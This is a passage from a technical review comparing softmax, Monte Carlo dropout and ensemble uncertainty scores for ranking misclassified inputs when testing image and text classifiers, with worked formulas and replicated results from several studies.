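Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach a different conclusion by letting the data choose the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to M networks that all fit the training data as well as possible. Bayes' rule multiplies each network's weight by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior and the ensemble average is an exact Bayesian average. The proof is sound for networks that reach the best possible fit, but the prior already rules out every network outside the ensemble, so being Bayesian in this sense does not guarantee that the members disagree where they should. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say that such a prior may be too strong.

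A tester can use either method without settling this dispute. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that an accurate averaged prediction does not require faithful samples from the posterior. The dispute matters more for disagreement scores, which depend on how much the networks differ and not only on their average. Osband and colleagues describe one way these scores can fail. Networks trained on data in which every outcome is zero may learn to predict zero everywhere, and then agree about situations absent from that data. To prevent this, they add a fixed random network to each ensemble member, so that members differ where the data do not force them to agree.

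### Four scores from a set of outputs

A tester can compute the same scores from T dropout passes or T ensemble members. Here p̄ is the mean output and p⁽ᵗ⁾ is the output of pass or member t.

| Score | How to compute it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax of the mean | 1 − largest value of p̄ | a low average probability for the predicted class |
| Predictive entropy | entropy of p̄ | an average output spread over several classes |
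| Mutual information | entropy of p̄ − average entropy of the p⁽ᵗ⁾ | differences between the outputs |
| Variation ratio | share of the p⁽ᵗ⁾ whose top class is not the most common one | split votes |

The first two apply scores used for a single softmax output to an averaged output. As with a single output, they rank inputs identically when there are only two classes. Mutual information and the variation ratio measure disagreement between outputs. Both are zero for every input if there is only one output, or if all passes are the same because the dropout rate is zero. In those cases, predictive entropy equals softmax entropy.

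"Variation ratio" has two definitions. Gal and colleagues define it as one minus the largest value of p̄, which is the max-softmax score of the mean. Weiss and Tonella count votes, as in the table. If each pass votes by drawing a class at random according to its softmax output, the share of votes against the winner approaches one minus the largest value of p̄ as the number of passes grows. If each pass votes for its top class, the votes don't reflect how confident each pass was. A five-member ensemble then has only five possible variation ratios, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the first three can occur with two classes. On an accurate network most inputs will tie at 0, and the tester needs another score to order them.

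### Predictive entropy splits into two parts

Predictive entropy equals the average entropy of the individual outputs plus the mutual information. To derive this, start from the entropy of the mean output, where the sums run over classes c and passes or members t:

predictive entropy = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c

The first p̄_c is an average over t, so it can be written out:

= −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ ln p̄_c

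Now replace ln p̄_c with ln p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ − ln(p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ / p̄_c), which is the same number:

= (1/T) Σ_t [−Σ_c p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ ln p_c⁽ᵗ⁾] + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ ln(p_c⁽ᵗ⁾ / p̄_c)

The first term is the average entropy of the individual outputs. The second is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each output from the mean, and it is the mutual information. Hence

predictive entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

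Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when two outputs are the same, so mutual information is zero exactly when all the outputs are identical. It is called mutual information because, if we pick a member at random and then draw a class according to its output, it is how much knowing the member tells us about the class. It cannot exceed ln T, which is 1.61 nats for five members.

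Three pairs of two-class outputs show how the parts can vary while the mean stays at (0.5, 0.5).

| Outputs of the two members | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0, if both break the tie the same way |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

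Predictive entropy is ln 2 (0.69 nats) and the max-softmax of the mean is 0.5 in every row, so only the disagreement scores distinguish the rows. In the first row, each member assigns probability 0.5 to each class. In the last, each member predicts one class with certainty, but the members disagree on which class. The middle row has almost no mutual information because the members' probabilities differ only slightly, but its variation ratio is as high as in the last row.

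### Disagreement cannot flag ambiguous inputs

Suppose five well-trained networks all correctly give the ambiguous digit a probability of 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 4. Whichever class they choose will be wrong about half the time. Mutual information is zero because the networks agree, just as it is for a clean digit that all five classify with complete confidence. Ranking inputs by mutual information would therefore put the ambiguous digit at the bottom of the list, although few inputs are more likely to be misclassified. Real networks never agree perfectly, so its score would be slightly above zero, but disagreement alone would still miss errors caused by ambiguity in the input.

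The max-softmax of the mean does not have this gap. If the values in p̄ are the true class probabilities, Chow's argument applies to the averaged prediction, and this score is the best possible. Mutual information can help only when p̄ is inaccurate, for example because the networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Even then, it fails if all the networks make the same confident mistake. If five networks give 0.99 to the same wrong class, all four scores are close to zero.

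Mutual information is better suited to active learning than to predicting misclassification. Gal and colleagues used it to choose which examples to label and add to the training set. Labelling an ambiguous digit teaches the network little, so a score that ignores ambiguity makes sense for this purpose. In their MNIST test, however, mutual information showed no clear advantage over the other two uncertainty scores. Starting from 20 labelled images, the network needed 295 images to reach 5% error with variation ratios, 335 with mutual information, 355 with predictive entropy and 835 with random selection. These are averages of three runs with one small network, so the differences between the first three may not mean much.

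The entropy identity is exact, but interpreting average entropy as ambiguity and mutual information as lack of knowledge is justified only if each member's output reflects the true ambiguity of the input. If all members give a flat softmax output for an unfamiliar image, their average entropy is high and their mutual information is low, so a gap in the training data is wrongly attributed to ambiguity. With dropout, the mutual information also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chose for other reasons.

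### Whose errors should the score predict?

Papers use these scores for two purposes. In the first, the system outputs the averaged prediction, and the score should predict when that average is wrong. In the second, the tester is examining one existing, fixed network, and uses the dropout passes or ensemble members only to compute a score.

Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty relative to a given input and the network that makes the prediction. They study supervisors, components that block uncertain predictions while a system is running. When they test an ensemble, the supervisor accepts or rejects the ensemble's own combined prediction. A good result therefore shows that an ensemble can detect its own errors, but not that it can find the errors of a different network.

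An ensemble of other networks can be confident about an input that the fixed network misclassifies. Suppose the fixed network classifies a photograph as a cat, while the average output of five other networks is 0.95 for dog, 0.04 for cat and 0.01 for fox. The ensemble's max-softmax score is only 0.05, so the photograph goes near the bottom of the list. But if the ensemble's probabilities are right, the fixed network has a 96% chance of being wrong. The appropriate score here is one minus the ensemble's average probability for the class that the fixed network chose. By the same reasoning as Chow's, that score gives the best possible order if the average probabilities are correct. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio do not depend on the fixed network's answer, so they can indicate that an input is hard for networks of this kind, but not that this particular network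 has misclassified it.

Monte Carlo dropout stays closer to the fixed network than an ensemble does, because all its passes use that network's own weights. But if the deployed network runs with dropout switched off, its answer may still differ from that of the averaged passes. A tester should therefore count errors in the prediction that users will receive, not in the averaged one. Experiments are needed to show whether either method ranks errors better than one softmax output.

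### Training runs and passes

| Method | Networks to train | Networks to store | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, with dropout | 1 | T |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |

For a test set of 10,000 images, single softmax scores require 10,000 forward passes, a five-member ensemble requires 50,000, and Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes per image requires a million. Gal and Ghahramani note that the dropout passes can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not increase, but Weiss and Tonella respond that devices with limited resources may not be able to do this. An ensemble's memory use grows in proportion to the number of members, and combining their predictions can slow real-time applications considerably, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes.

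A tester scores the inputs once and then pays people to label them, so the number of training runs matters more than prediction speed. If the network under test already exists, a five-member ensemble takes four more runs when that network is a member and five when it isn't. Weiss and Tonella used ensembles of 50. Their whole study took 246 trained networks and more than three billion individual predictions, spread over two workstations with three graphics processors in total.

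Building an ensemble also requires the training data and procedure, which a tester may not have. Monte Carlo dropout needs neither, but the network must already contain dropout layers. For ImageNet, Weiss and Tonella used eight pretrained networks with dropout layers, so they could compare Monte Carlo dropout with single softmax outputs, but they left out deep ensembles.

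## How well do softmax scores rank misclassified inputs?

Studies since 2016 have consistently found that softmax scores rank errors much better than chance on ordinary test data. How much better depends on the task, the network's accuracy and how researchers build the test set.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the max-softmax score on image recognition, text classification and part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on). A random ranking would have an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the error rate.

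| Task (2016 networks) | Error rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| IMDb film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Reuters news, 6 topics | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Reuters news, 40 topics | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
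| Tagging, Wall Street Journal | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Tagging, Twitter | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel called an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, though they described this scale as debatable and imprecise. The scores look weaker by precision-recall area. On MNIST, an area of 0.48 means that, averaged over the errors, only about half of the inputs ranked at or above each error were errors. This is still much better than labelling digits at random, which would take about 59 labels to find one error.

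### Correlation with misclassification

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) compared four uncertainty scores, max-softmax and three computed from 50 dropout passes, with surprise adequacy scores, which measure how unusual an input's internal activations are compared with those of the training data. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides the distance to the nearest training example of the same class by a distance to another class. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how likely the activations are given the training data.

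On real images, Ma and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.4 between uncertainty and misclassification, which they called moderate. It rose to about 0.6 when they added adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to make the network misclassify them. Their main measure was the Kendall correlation, which cannot get high when errors are rare.

The ceiling follows from the definition. With N inputs and M errors, there are M(N − M) pairs of one error and one correct input. The numerator of the usual version of the coefficient is the number of these pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, which is M(N − M)(2 × AUROC − 1). The denominator is the square root of M(N − M) times the number of all pairs, N(N − 1)/2. For a large test set with error rate e and no tied scores, this gives

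Kendall correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(2e(1 − e))

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 7.7% of the real test images, so even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only 0.38 with misclassification. The max-softmax score reached 0.32, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, the same as Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure for CIFAR-10. Adding 5,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 real ones raised the error rate to 38% and the highest possible correlation to 0.69. The score's correlation would have risen to 0.59 with the same AUROC, but it rose to 0.66 because the AUROC also increased to 0.98. Most of the increase in correlation therefore came from the larger share of errors, and the rest from better ranking.

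In this first version of the paper, LSA and DSA had correlations close to zero. For a later journal version, Ma and colleagues used published code for surprise adequacy instead of writing their own, and tested eight networks on three image sets. DSA then did much better, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.32 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, against 0.36 and 0.34 for max-softmax. Max-softmax beat DSA on all eight networks, but often only slightly. The abstract's claim that uncertainty scores are three times stronger than surprise adequacy is true only for the largest gaps.

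### The 2022 replication

Weiss and Tonella ran the most thorough of the early comparisons. They set out to replicate Feng and colleagues' finding that DeepGini ranked errors better than neuron coverage and surprise adequacy. They wrote their own code without consulting the original and compared 39 methods: 24 based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise adequacy and five on uncertainty. Random differences in training can change results, so they trained 100 networks for each of four tasks.

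Each task had a clean test set and a second set that added corrupted inputs to the clean ones. The image corruptions included noise, blur and brightness changes. For the film reviews, Weiss and Tonella imitated typing errors, autocorrect mistakes and poor word-by-word translation. The table gives APFD in percent for some of the methods, and the time each took to rank an MNIST test set. The second column for each task gives results for the set with corrupted inputs.

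| Method | MNIST | + corrupted | Fashion-MNIST | + corrupted | CIFAR-10 | + corrupted | IMDb | + corrupted | Seconds (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 98.22 | 88.09 | 86.42 | 72.26 | 70.81 | 68.79 | 73.52 | 68.93 | 1 |
| Margin | 98.21 | 88.61 | 86.28 | 71.80 | 70.55 | 68.47 | 73.52 | 68.93 | 1 |
| DeepGini | 98.22 | 87.80 | 86.35 | 72.36 | 70.89 | 68.90 | 73.52 | 68.93 | 1 |
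| Softmax entropy | 98.20 | 87.27 | 86.03 | 72.47 | 70.97 | 69.03 | 73.52 | 68.93 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.35 | 90.59 | 83.71 | 73.07 | – | – | 60.38 | 56.56 | 221 |
| DSA | 92.48 | 69.73 | 76.71 | 71.48 | 61.17 | 57.93 | 66.20 | 65.18 | 1,060 |
| LSA, one model per class | 87.47 | 65.13 | 60.99 | 64.26 | 49.77 | 47.28 | 55.83 | 56.14 | 152 |
| Neuron coverage (NAC) | 38.64 | 44.97 | 41.25 | 45.35 | 48.58 | 46.52 | 26.53 | 30.82 | 11 |

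The results for the four softmax scores are never more than 1.4 points apart, and on IMDb they are identical, as they must be with two classes. Weiss and Tonella compared every pair of methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, corrected for the 741 comparisons, and found no significant differences among DeepGini, max-softmax and entropy. They confirmed that DeepGini beats surprise adequacy and neuron coverage, but max-softmax, the simplest baseline, did about as well as DeepGini.

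On the clean sets, DSA trails the softmax scores by six to ten points, but on corrupted Fashion-MNIST images it is at most one point behind. DSA also needs far more computation, because it compares each test input's activations with those of the training examples. Monte Carlo dropout, with 200 passes per input and the variation ratio as its score, beats the softmax scores on both corrupted image sets but does worse on clean images and on film reviews.

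Weiss and Tonella also used the rankings to choose inputs for retraining. The softmax scores, dropout and DSA did not differ significantly here, and the best of them improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points more than random selection. This task differs from finding errors because a misclassified input is not always a useful training example.

### How much of the fall on corrupted data comes from the error rate?

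Every softmax score has a lower APFD on the sets with corrupted inputs. The network also makes more mistakes on these sets, which by itself lowers APFD. The formula APFD = 0.5 + (1 − e)(AUROC − 0.5) separates the effect of the error rate e from that of ranking quality, measured by AUROC. The table applies the formula to the max-softmax score, using the accuracies Weiss and Tonella report for their networks before retraining.

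| Task | Error rate, clean and with corruption | Fall in APFD (points) | Fall if AUROC had stayed the same | AUROC, clean and with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9%, 6.3% | 10.1 | 2.7 | 0.99, 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.9%, 27.8% | 14.2 | 7.3 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8%, 35.3% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.80, 0.79 |
| IMDb | 16.3%, 19.7% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.78, 0.74 |

These figures are approximate because they combine averages over 100 networks and use accuracies measured on only part of each test set. The higher error rate could explain about a quarter of the fall on MNIST, half on Fashion-MNIST, two-thirds on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on IMDb. The rest is a real loss of ranking quality, largest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

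After the same conversion, DSA's AUROC is 0.80 on both Fashion-MNIST sets and 0.69 on both IMDb sets. Corruption hardly affected its ranking on these two tasks, while the softmax scores lost much of their lead. On MNIST, however, DSA fell from 0.93 to 0.71, much more than any softmax score did.

The sets with corruption still contain all the clean inputs, which make up about half of the total. A score can therefore do well partly by separating clean inputs from corrupted ones. Ranking errors among corrupted inputs alone is harder.

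### Why neuron coverage does not find errors

Neuron coverage comes from an analogy with ordinary software, where testers try to run every line of code at least once. In the simplest version, a neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold, and inputs get priority if they cover many neurons, or many that earlier inputs have not covered. Other versions divide each neuron's output range into sections, or check whether outputs fall outside the range seen in training.

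Feng and colleagues found practical problems with ranking test inputs by neuron coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits reached the same coverage as the whole set. No remaining input adds coverage after those 22, so the method has little basis for ranking the rest. Another version counts the k most active neurons in each layer, and by definition every input covers the same number of them. A third version, in its more detailed setting, had not finished after 12 hours.

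The coverage methods also rank errors badly. In the journal version of their study, Ma and colleagues found that the methods' correlations with misclassification were mostly near zero and sometimes negative. Most of Weiss and Tonella's coverage results were close to the 50% expected from a random order. The best coverage results in their main table were 60% on clean data (IMDb) and 70% on corrupted data (MNIST), both well below the results for softmax scores.

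On the clean IMDb reviews, one coverage method had an APFD of 26.5%, far worse than random. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of x into 1 − x, so the reversed order would have scored 73.5%, about the same as ranking by softmax score. Those networks tended to classify correctly the reviews that strongly activated many neurons. A tester could not have known this without labels, so coverage does not reliably show which end of the list to start from.

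Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, studied the related task of building whole test sets. They also concluded that coverage criteria are inadequate for finding as many faults as possible with natural inputs.

### Replications since 2023

*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) compared the same four softmax scores on 15 networks, three trained on each of five image sets. On clean data, the best and worst of the four were never more than 0.8 points of APFD apart. Entropy had the highest or joint highest value on 14 of the 15 networks, and the margin score had the lowest on all 15. This pattern is too regular to be chance, so the smaller softmax values probably carry some information about errors. But entropy's lead over max-softmax was always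 less than half a point, which would rarely matter to a tester.

Bao and colleagues then improved all four scores by using similar inputs. For each test input, they average the softmax outputs of the ten other test inputs with the most similar internal representations. They mix this average in equal parts with the input's own softmax output and compute the usual score from the result. This helps with confident errors. For example, the network classified an image of a horse as a bird with 99% confidence, although it correctly recognised the five most similar images as horses. Mixing in those images' outputs makes the prediction look much less certain.

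| Image set | Best average gain in APFD (points) | Gain in test relative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.7 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 19% |
| SVHN | 4.1 | 24% |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 6.1 | 17% |

The last column gives the relative increase in test relative coverage, averaged over budgets up to the number of errors. On MNIST, a two-point gain in APFD corresponds to finding a third more errors at small budgets. A small difference in APFD can therefore mean a large difference in errors found when a tester can label only a few inputs, especially on accurate networks.

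The gains depend on how the software measures similarity. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, Bao and colleagues got larger gains from a separate network they trained without labels, but on SVHN the representations of the network under test worked better. A tester cannot easily tell in advance which to use.

Bao and colleagues also tested corrupted images, apparently without mixing in clean ones. The max-softmax APFD was about 78% on MNIST and between 56% and 59% on Fashion-MNIST. The conversion formula gives Fashion-MNIST AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.81 on Weiss and Tonella's mixed set. DSA beat all four softmax scores on four of the nine networks, by at most about one point. A 2026 comparison of 15 test selection metrics also favoured DSA.

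### Accurate networks rank their errors better

When converted to AUROC, the published results follow network accuracy quite closely. Weiss and Tonella's APFD of 71% on clean CIFAR-10 looks poor beside Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC of 0.93 on the same images, but the two studies used very different networks.

| Study | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 95% | max-softmax | 0.93 |
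| Ma and colleagues, first version | 92% | max-softmax | 0.93 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 80% | softmax entropy | 0.85 |
| Weiss and Tonella | 69% | max-softmax | 0.80 |
| Bao and colleagues | 66% to 70% | max-softmax | 0.77 to 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.93 with 5% errors would give an APFD of 0.91. The low APFD in the 2022 study therefore comes from a weak classifier, which makes more errors and whose confidence separates them less well. The studies also differ in architecture and training, so the table is not proof that accuracy itself improves the ranking. In Bao and colleagues' SVHN results, the least accurate of the three networks instead had the highest AUROC, at 0.92 against 0.90 for the others. Still, results from a CIFAR-10 network with 70% accuracy are a poor guide to those from a well-trained one.

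### Methods that use more than the softmax output

Recent work suggests that softmax scores miss many errors when testers can label only a few inputs. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues studied 68 image classifiers made by fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing network on a smaller set of new data. Their method, MetaSel, trains another model to predict errors from the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks. If the two networks behave differently on an input, it probably lies where fine-tuning moved the boundary between classes, and the fine-tuned network is more likely to misclassify it.

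MetaSel had higher test relative coverage than ten other methods, including max-softmax, margin, DeepGini and DSA, at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set. Its average improvement over the methods that most often came second was between 28% and 56%. The runner-up changed with the network, the budget and the severity of the shift between the original and the new data, so no softmax score was reliably second best. MetaSel needs access to the original network, which a tester does not always have.

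Another problem, which *DeepGD* also addressed, is that the errors at the top of the list may share one underlying cause. *SETS* (2026) combines uncertainty with diversity to avoid this, and is designed to be faster than earlier search-based methods.

### Do adversarial test inputs flatter softmax scores?

Many early studies, including those by Feng et al. and Ma et al., added adversarial images to their test sets to obtain more errors. Weiss and Tonella argue that this gives softmax scores an unfair advantage. Most attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so the wrong class ends up only slightly ahead of the correct one. Softmax scores rank such near ties as likely errors. Adversarial changes also depend on the internals of the attacked network, so they do not represent the inputs it would receive in use.

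Weiss and Tonella note that DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was over 98% in Feng and colleagues' original experiments with adversarial images, but more than ten points lower in their own experiments with corrupted images. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues used the rescaled APFD, which equals AUROC. Their test set contained 10,000 original and 39,705 adversarial images. If the network misclassified most of the adversarial images, even a perfect ranking could reach an ordinary APFD of only about 0.6, so their value of 0.991 must be the rescaled one.

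The fair comparison is therefore between the AUROCs, which were 0.991 with adversarial images and 0.90 with corrupted ones. The gap of about 0.09 supports the objection, although the two studies used different networks. Ma and colleagues kept the network the same and found that adding adversarial images raised the AUROC of max-softmax on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.98. They concluded that such images are not a challenging test for selection methods.

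Bao and colleagues' results show that the bias can also run in the other direction. On test sets from four attack algorithms, DSA had a higher APFD than all four softmax scores on 8 of 15 networks, including all six for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On one MNIST network, DSA scored 84% and max-softmax 62%, compared with 86% for a perfect ranking. The DSA and max-softmax scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.66. Bao and colleagues suggest that surprise adequacy does well here because it measures how far an input is from the training data.

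Attack settings may explain the conflict. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that alter an image step by step until the network misclassifies it, which tends to leave the image close to the boundary between two classes. An attack that continues until it reaches a fixed limit can push the image well past the boundary, making the network confident in the wrong answer. A softmax score would then rank the image among the least likely to be misclassified.

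Softmax scores can therefore look better or worse on adversarial test sets than on natural errors, and comparisons that use adversarial test sets depend heavily on the attack. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built test sets specifically to mislead the scores in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

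## Do dropout and ensembles beat a single network at ranking errors?

On the largest image sets, dropout and ensembles rank errors only slightly better than a single network. Averaging several networks or dropout passes may make the prediction wrong less often, and the uncertainty score may rank the remaining errors higher. A tester who wants to find errors cares mainly about the ranking, but many published comparisons use measures that mix ranking quality with accuracy.

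Better accuracy can even make a ranking look worse. In the earlier ten-input example, the errors were at ranks 1 and 4 and AUROC was 0.875. Suppose that averaging several networks corrects the error at rank 1 and leaves every score unchanged. The remaining error ranks above six of the nine correct inputs, so AUROC falls to 6/9, or 0.67. Yet the system makes half as many errors, and a user who accepts only its most confident answers never sees more errors than before. This could easily happen, because averaging most readily changes answers about which the network was already uncertain, and errors among those answers are the easiest to rank near the top.

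Critics of AUROC had pointed out the same effect in reverse, that a network's AUROC could rise if its least confident correct answers became errors with their scores unchanged. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) reply in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that this is unlikely in real networks. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.03. Within families of networks, it ranged from 0.84 among 31 vision transformers to −0.68 among 28 XCiT networks. So the pattern in the CIFAR-10 studies, where more accurate networks mostly ranked their errors better, is not a general rule.

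### Supervisors that reject uncertain inputs

Weiss and Tonella compared the methods as supervisors, which block a running system's uncertain predictions. They tested them on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet, with a clean and a corrupted test set for each. The traffic sign images were often of poor quality, and some signs were much more common than others.

They tested four types of network:

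- a single network with its ordinary softmax output
- the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, using up to 100 passes
- a deep ensemble of 50 networks
- a Flipout network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number.

The ImageNet experiments included only single networks and dropout. The scores for single networks were max-softmax, margin and softmax entropy. The scores for the other types were variation ratio, predictive entropy, mutual information and the max-softmax of the mean, which cover both averaged confidence and disagreement among predictions.

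A supervisor needs a threshold above which it rejects an input. Weiss and Tonella set this on clean validation data, aiming to reject 1%, 5% or 10% of the inputs that the network classified correctly. These rejections are false alarms. They then combined two results on the test data, the share of inputs accepted (R) and the accuracy on those inputs (A), in one measure:

S₁ = 2AR / (A + R)

This is the harmonic mean of A and R, so a supervisor needs reasonable values of both to score well.

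Every supervisor raised or maintained accuracy on the inputs it accepted. The single network classified 76% of the corrupted MNIST set correctly. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, its max-softmax supervisor accepted only 49% of those inputs, but the network classified 96% of the accepted inputs correctly.

No method had the best S₁ on every task and threshold. Weiss and Tonella ranked the 15 combinations of network and score, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the results over the three tasks for which they trained their own networks.

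| Network | Average rank of its scores by S₁ |
|---|---|
| Single network | 6.22 (max-softmax), 6.22 (margin), 6.67 (entropy) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.11 (mutual information) to 7.33 (variation ratio) |
| Deep ensemble | 2.83 (variation ratio), 6.08 to 7.61 (other scores) |
| Flipout | 12.17 to 13.11 |

Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles where computing power allows, and describe single networks as a good compromise between performance and computing requirements. The Flipout networks were hard to train. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy was about 70%, compared with 82% for the single network, and early attempts on traffic signs reached only 6%. Weiss and Tonella had replaced the layers of an existing network without redesigning it, and they warn against generalising from this result to all networks of this kind.

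### Why S₁ says little about ranking

The average ranks look like evidence about how well each method detects errors, but S₁ hardly depends on that. Let a be the network's accuracy on all inputs and f the false alarm rate. The product A × R is the share of all inputs that the network gets right and the supervisor accepts, which equals a(1 − f). Hence

S₁ = 2a(1 − f) / (A + R)

The numerator of this fraction does not depend on how many errors the supervisor catches. Catching more errors raises A but lowers R, so the denominator changes little.

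If a network has 82% accuracy and its supervisor has a 10% false alarm rate, catching every error gives an A of 1 and an R of 0.738, so S₁ is 0.849. Rejecting a random tenth of all inputs instead gives an A of 0.82 and an R of 0.90, so S₁ is 0.858. Random rejection scores slightly higher than catching every error because S₁ mostly reflects the network's accuracy and the false alarm rate.

The way thresholds are set helps to explain the variation ratio's lead. Weiss and Tonella note that the ratio can take only a limited number of values, so a threshold cannot match the intended false alarm rate exactly. On clean MNIST digits, the ensemble's variation ratio rejected only about 4% of correct inputs when the target was 10%, while its other scores rejected about 9%. Fewer false alarms raise S₁, even if the ranking is no better.

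The published figures allow a more direct comparison, using the share of errors that the supervisor catches, which is 1 − (1 − A)R / (1 − a). The table shows this share for the clean test sets with the 10% target. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Task | Network and score | Accuracy on all inputs | Inputs accepted | Accuracy on accepted | S₁ | False alarms | Errors caught |
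|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single, max-softmax | 82% | 83% | 89% | 0.86 | 10% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout, max-softmax of the mean | 82% | 83% | 89% | 0.86 | 10% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, max-softmax of the mean | 86% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 | 9% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, mutual information | 86% | 83% | 93% | 0.88 | 10% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | Single, max-softmax | 79% | 74% | 96% | 0.84 | 10% | 86% |
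| Traffic signs | Single, entropy | 79% | 71% | 98% | 0.82 | 12% | 93% |
| Traffic signs | Dropout, max-softmax of the mean | 80% | 69% | 98% | 0.81 | 15% | 93% |
| Traffic signs | Ensemble, max-softmax of the mean | 81% | 68% | 99% | 0.81 | 17% | 96% |
| Traffic signs | Ensemble, variation ratio | 81% | 77% | 97% | 0.86 | 8% | 88% |
| ImageNet | Single, max-softmax | 74% | 79% | 84% | 0.81 | 10% | 51% |
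| ImageNet | Dropout, max-softmax of the mean | 74% | 78% | 85% | 0.81 | 10% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble made fewer errors than the single network, and its supervisor caught a larger share of them, 64% against 49%, at about the same false alarm rate. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since the true values must lie between about 60% and 69% for the ensemble and 45% and 53% for the single network. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 910 errors got past the single network's supervisor and 500 got past the ensemble's. If the ensemble's supervisor had caught only 49% of its 1,400 errors, about 710 would have got past. Roughly half of the drop in missed errors therefore came from making fewer errors and half from ranking them better.

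A tester would see less benefit. Each supervisor rejected about 1,700 inputs, and labelling them would have revealed about 900 errors. The ensemble ranked its errors better but had fewer to find, only 1,400, so its test relative coverage at that budget would be 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the single network.

The methods differ less on the other tasks. On traffic signs, dropout caught the same share of errors as the single network's entropy, but with more false alarms. The ensemble's variation ratio did slightly better than the single network's max-softmax score. On ImageNet, the gap between 51% and 55% could be due to rounding. On clean MNIST, the accuracies on accepted inputs are so close to 100% that rounding hides the number of errors missed.

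### Larger tests on ImageNet

Galil and colleagues used max-softmax as their main score for all 523 networks and tested Monte Carlo dropout on 11 of them. For the dropout test, they made 30 passes per image and ranked the images by predictive entropy. Dropout lowered the AUROC of all 11 networks.

| Network | Single, max-softmax (AUROC) | Dropout, predictive entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 0.869 | 0.861 |
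| MobileNetV3 Small | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.861 | 0.847 |
| VGG16 | 0.868 | 0.850 |
| VGG11 without batch normalisation | 0.862 | 0.839 |

The loss averaged 0.017 over the 11 networks. Accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so almost all of the change was in the ranking. But the comparison changes the score as well as the method, and with 1,000 classes, entropy can order inputs very differently from max-softmax.

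The ImageNet results of Weiss and Tonella suggest that entropy was at least part of the cause. By the calculation above, entropy caught about 48% of errors with or without dropout, while the max-softmax score caught 51% for a single network and 55% with dropout. Their networks were different and the gaps are small, but these figures show no sign that dropout itself harmed the ranking. A fairer test would use the max-softmax score with and without dropout. The 2022 replication by the same pair had a similar problem, since it scored dropout only by the variation ratio.

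The choice of single network matters at least as much as dropout. The best of the 523 classifiers, a vision transformer, had an AUROC of 0.885. Plex L, a larger model designed for good uncertainty estimates, reached 0.877. Galil and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUROC more than the other training methods they compared. They did not test deep ensembles in this comparison.

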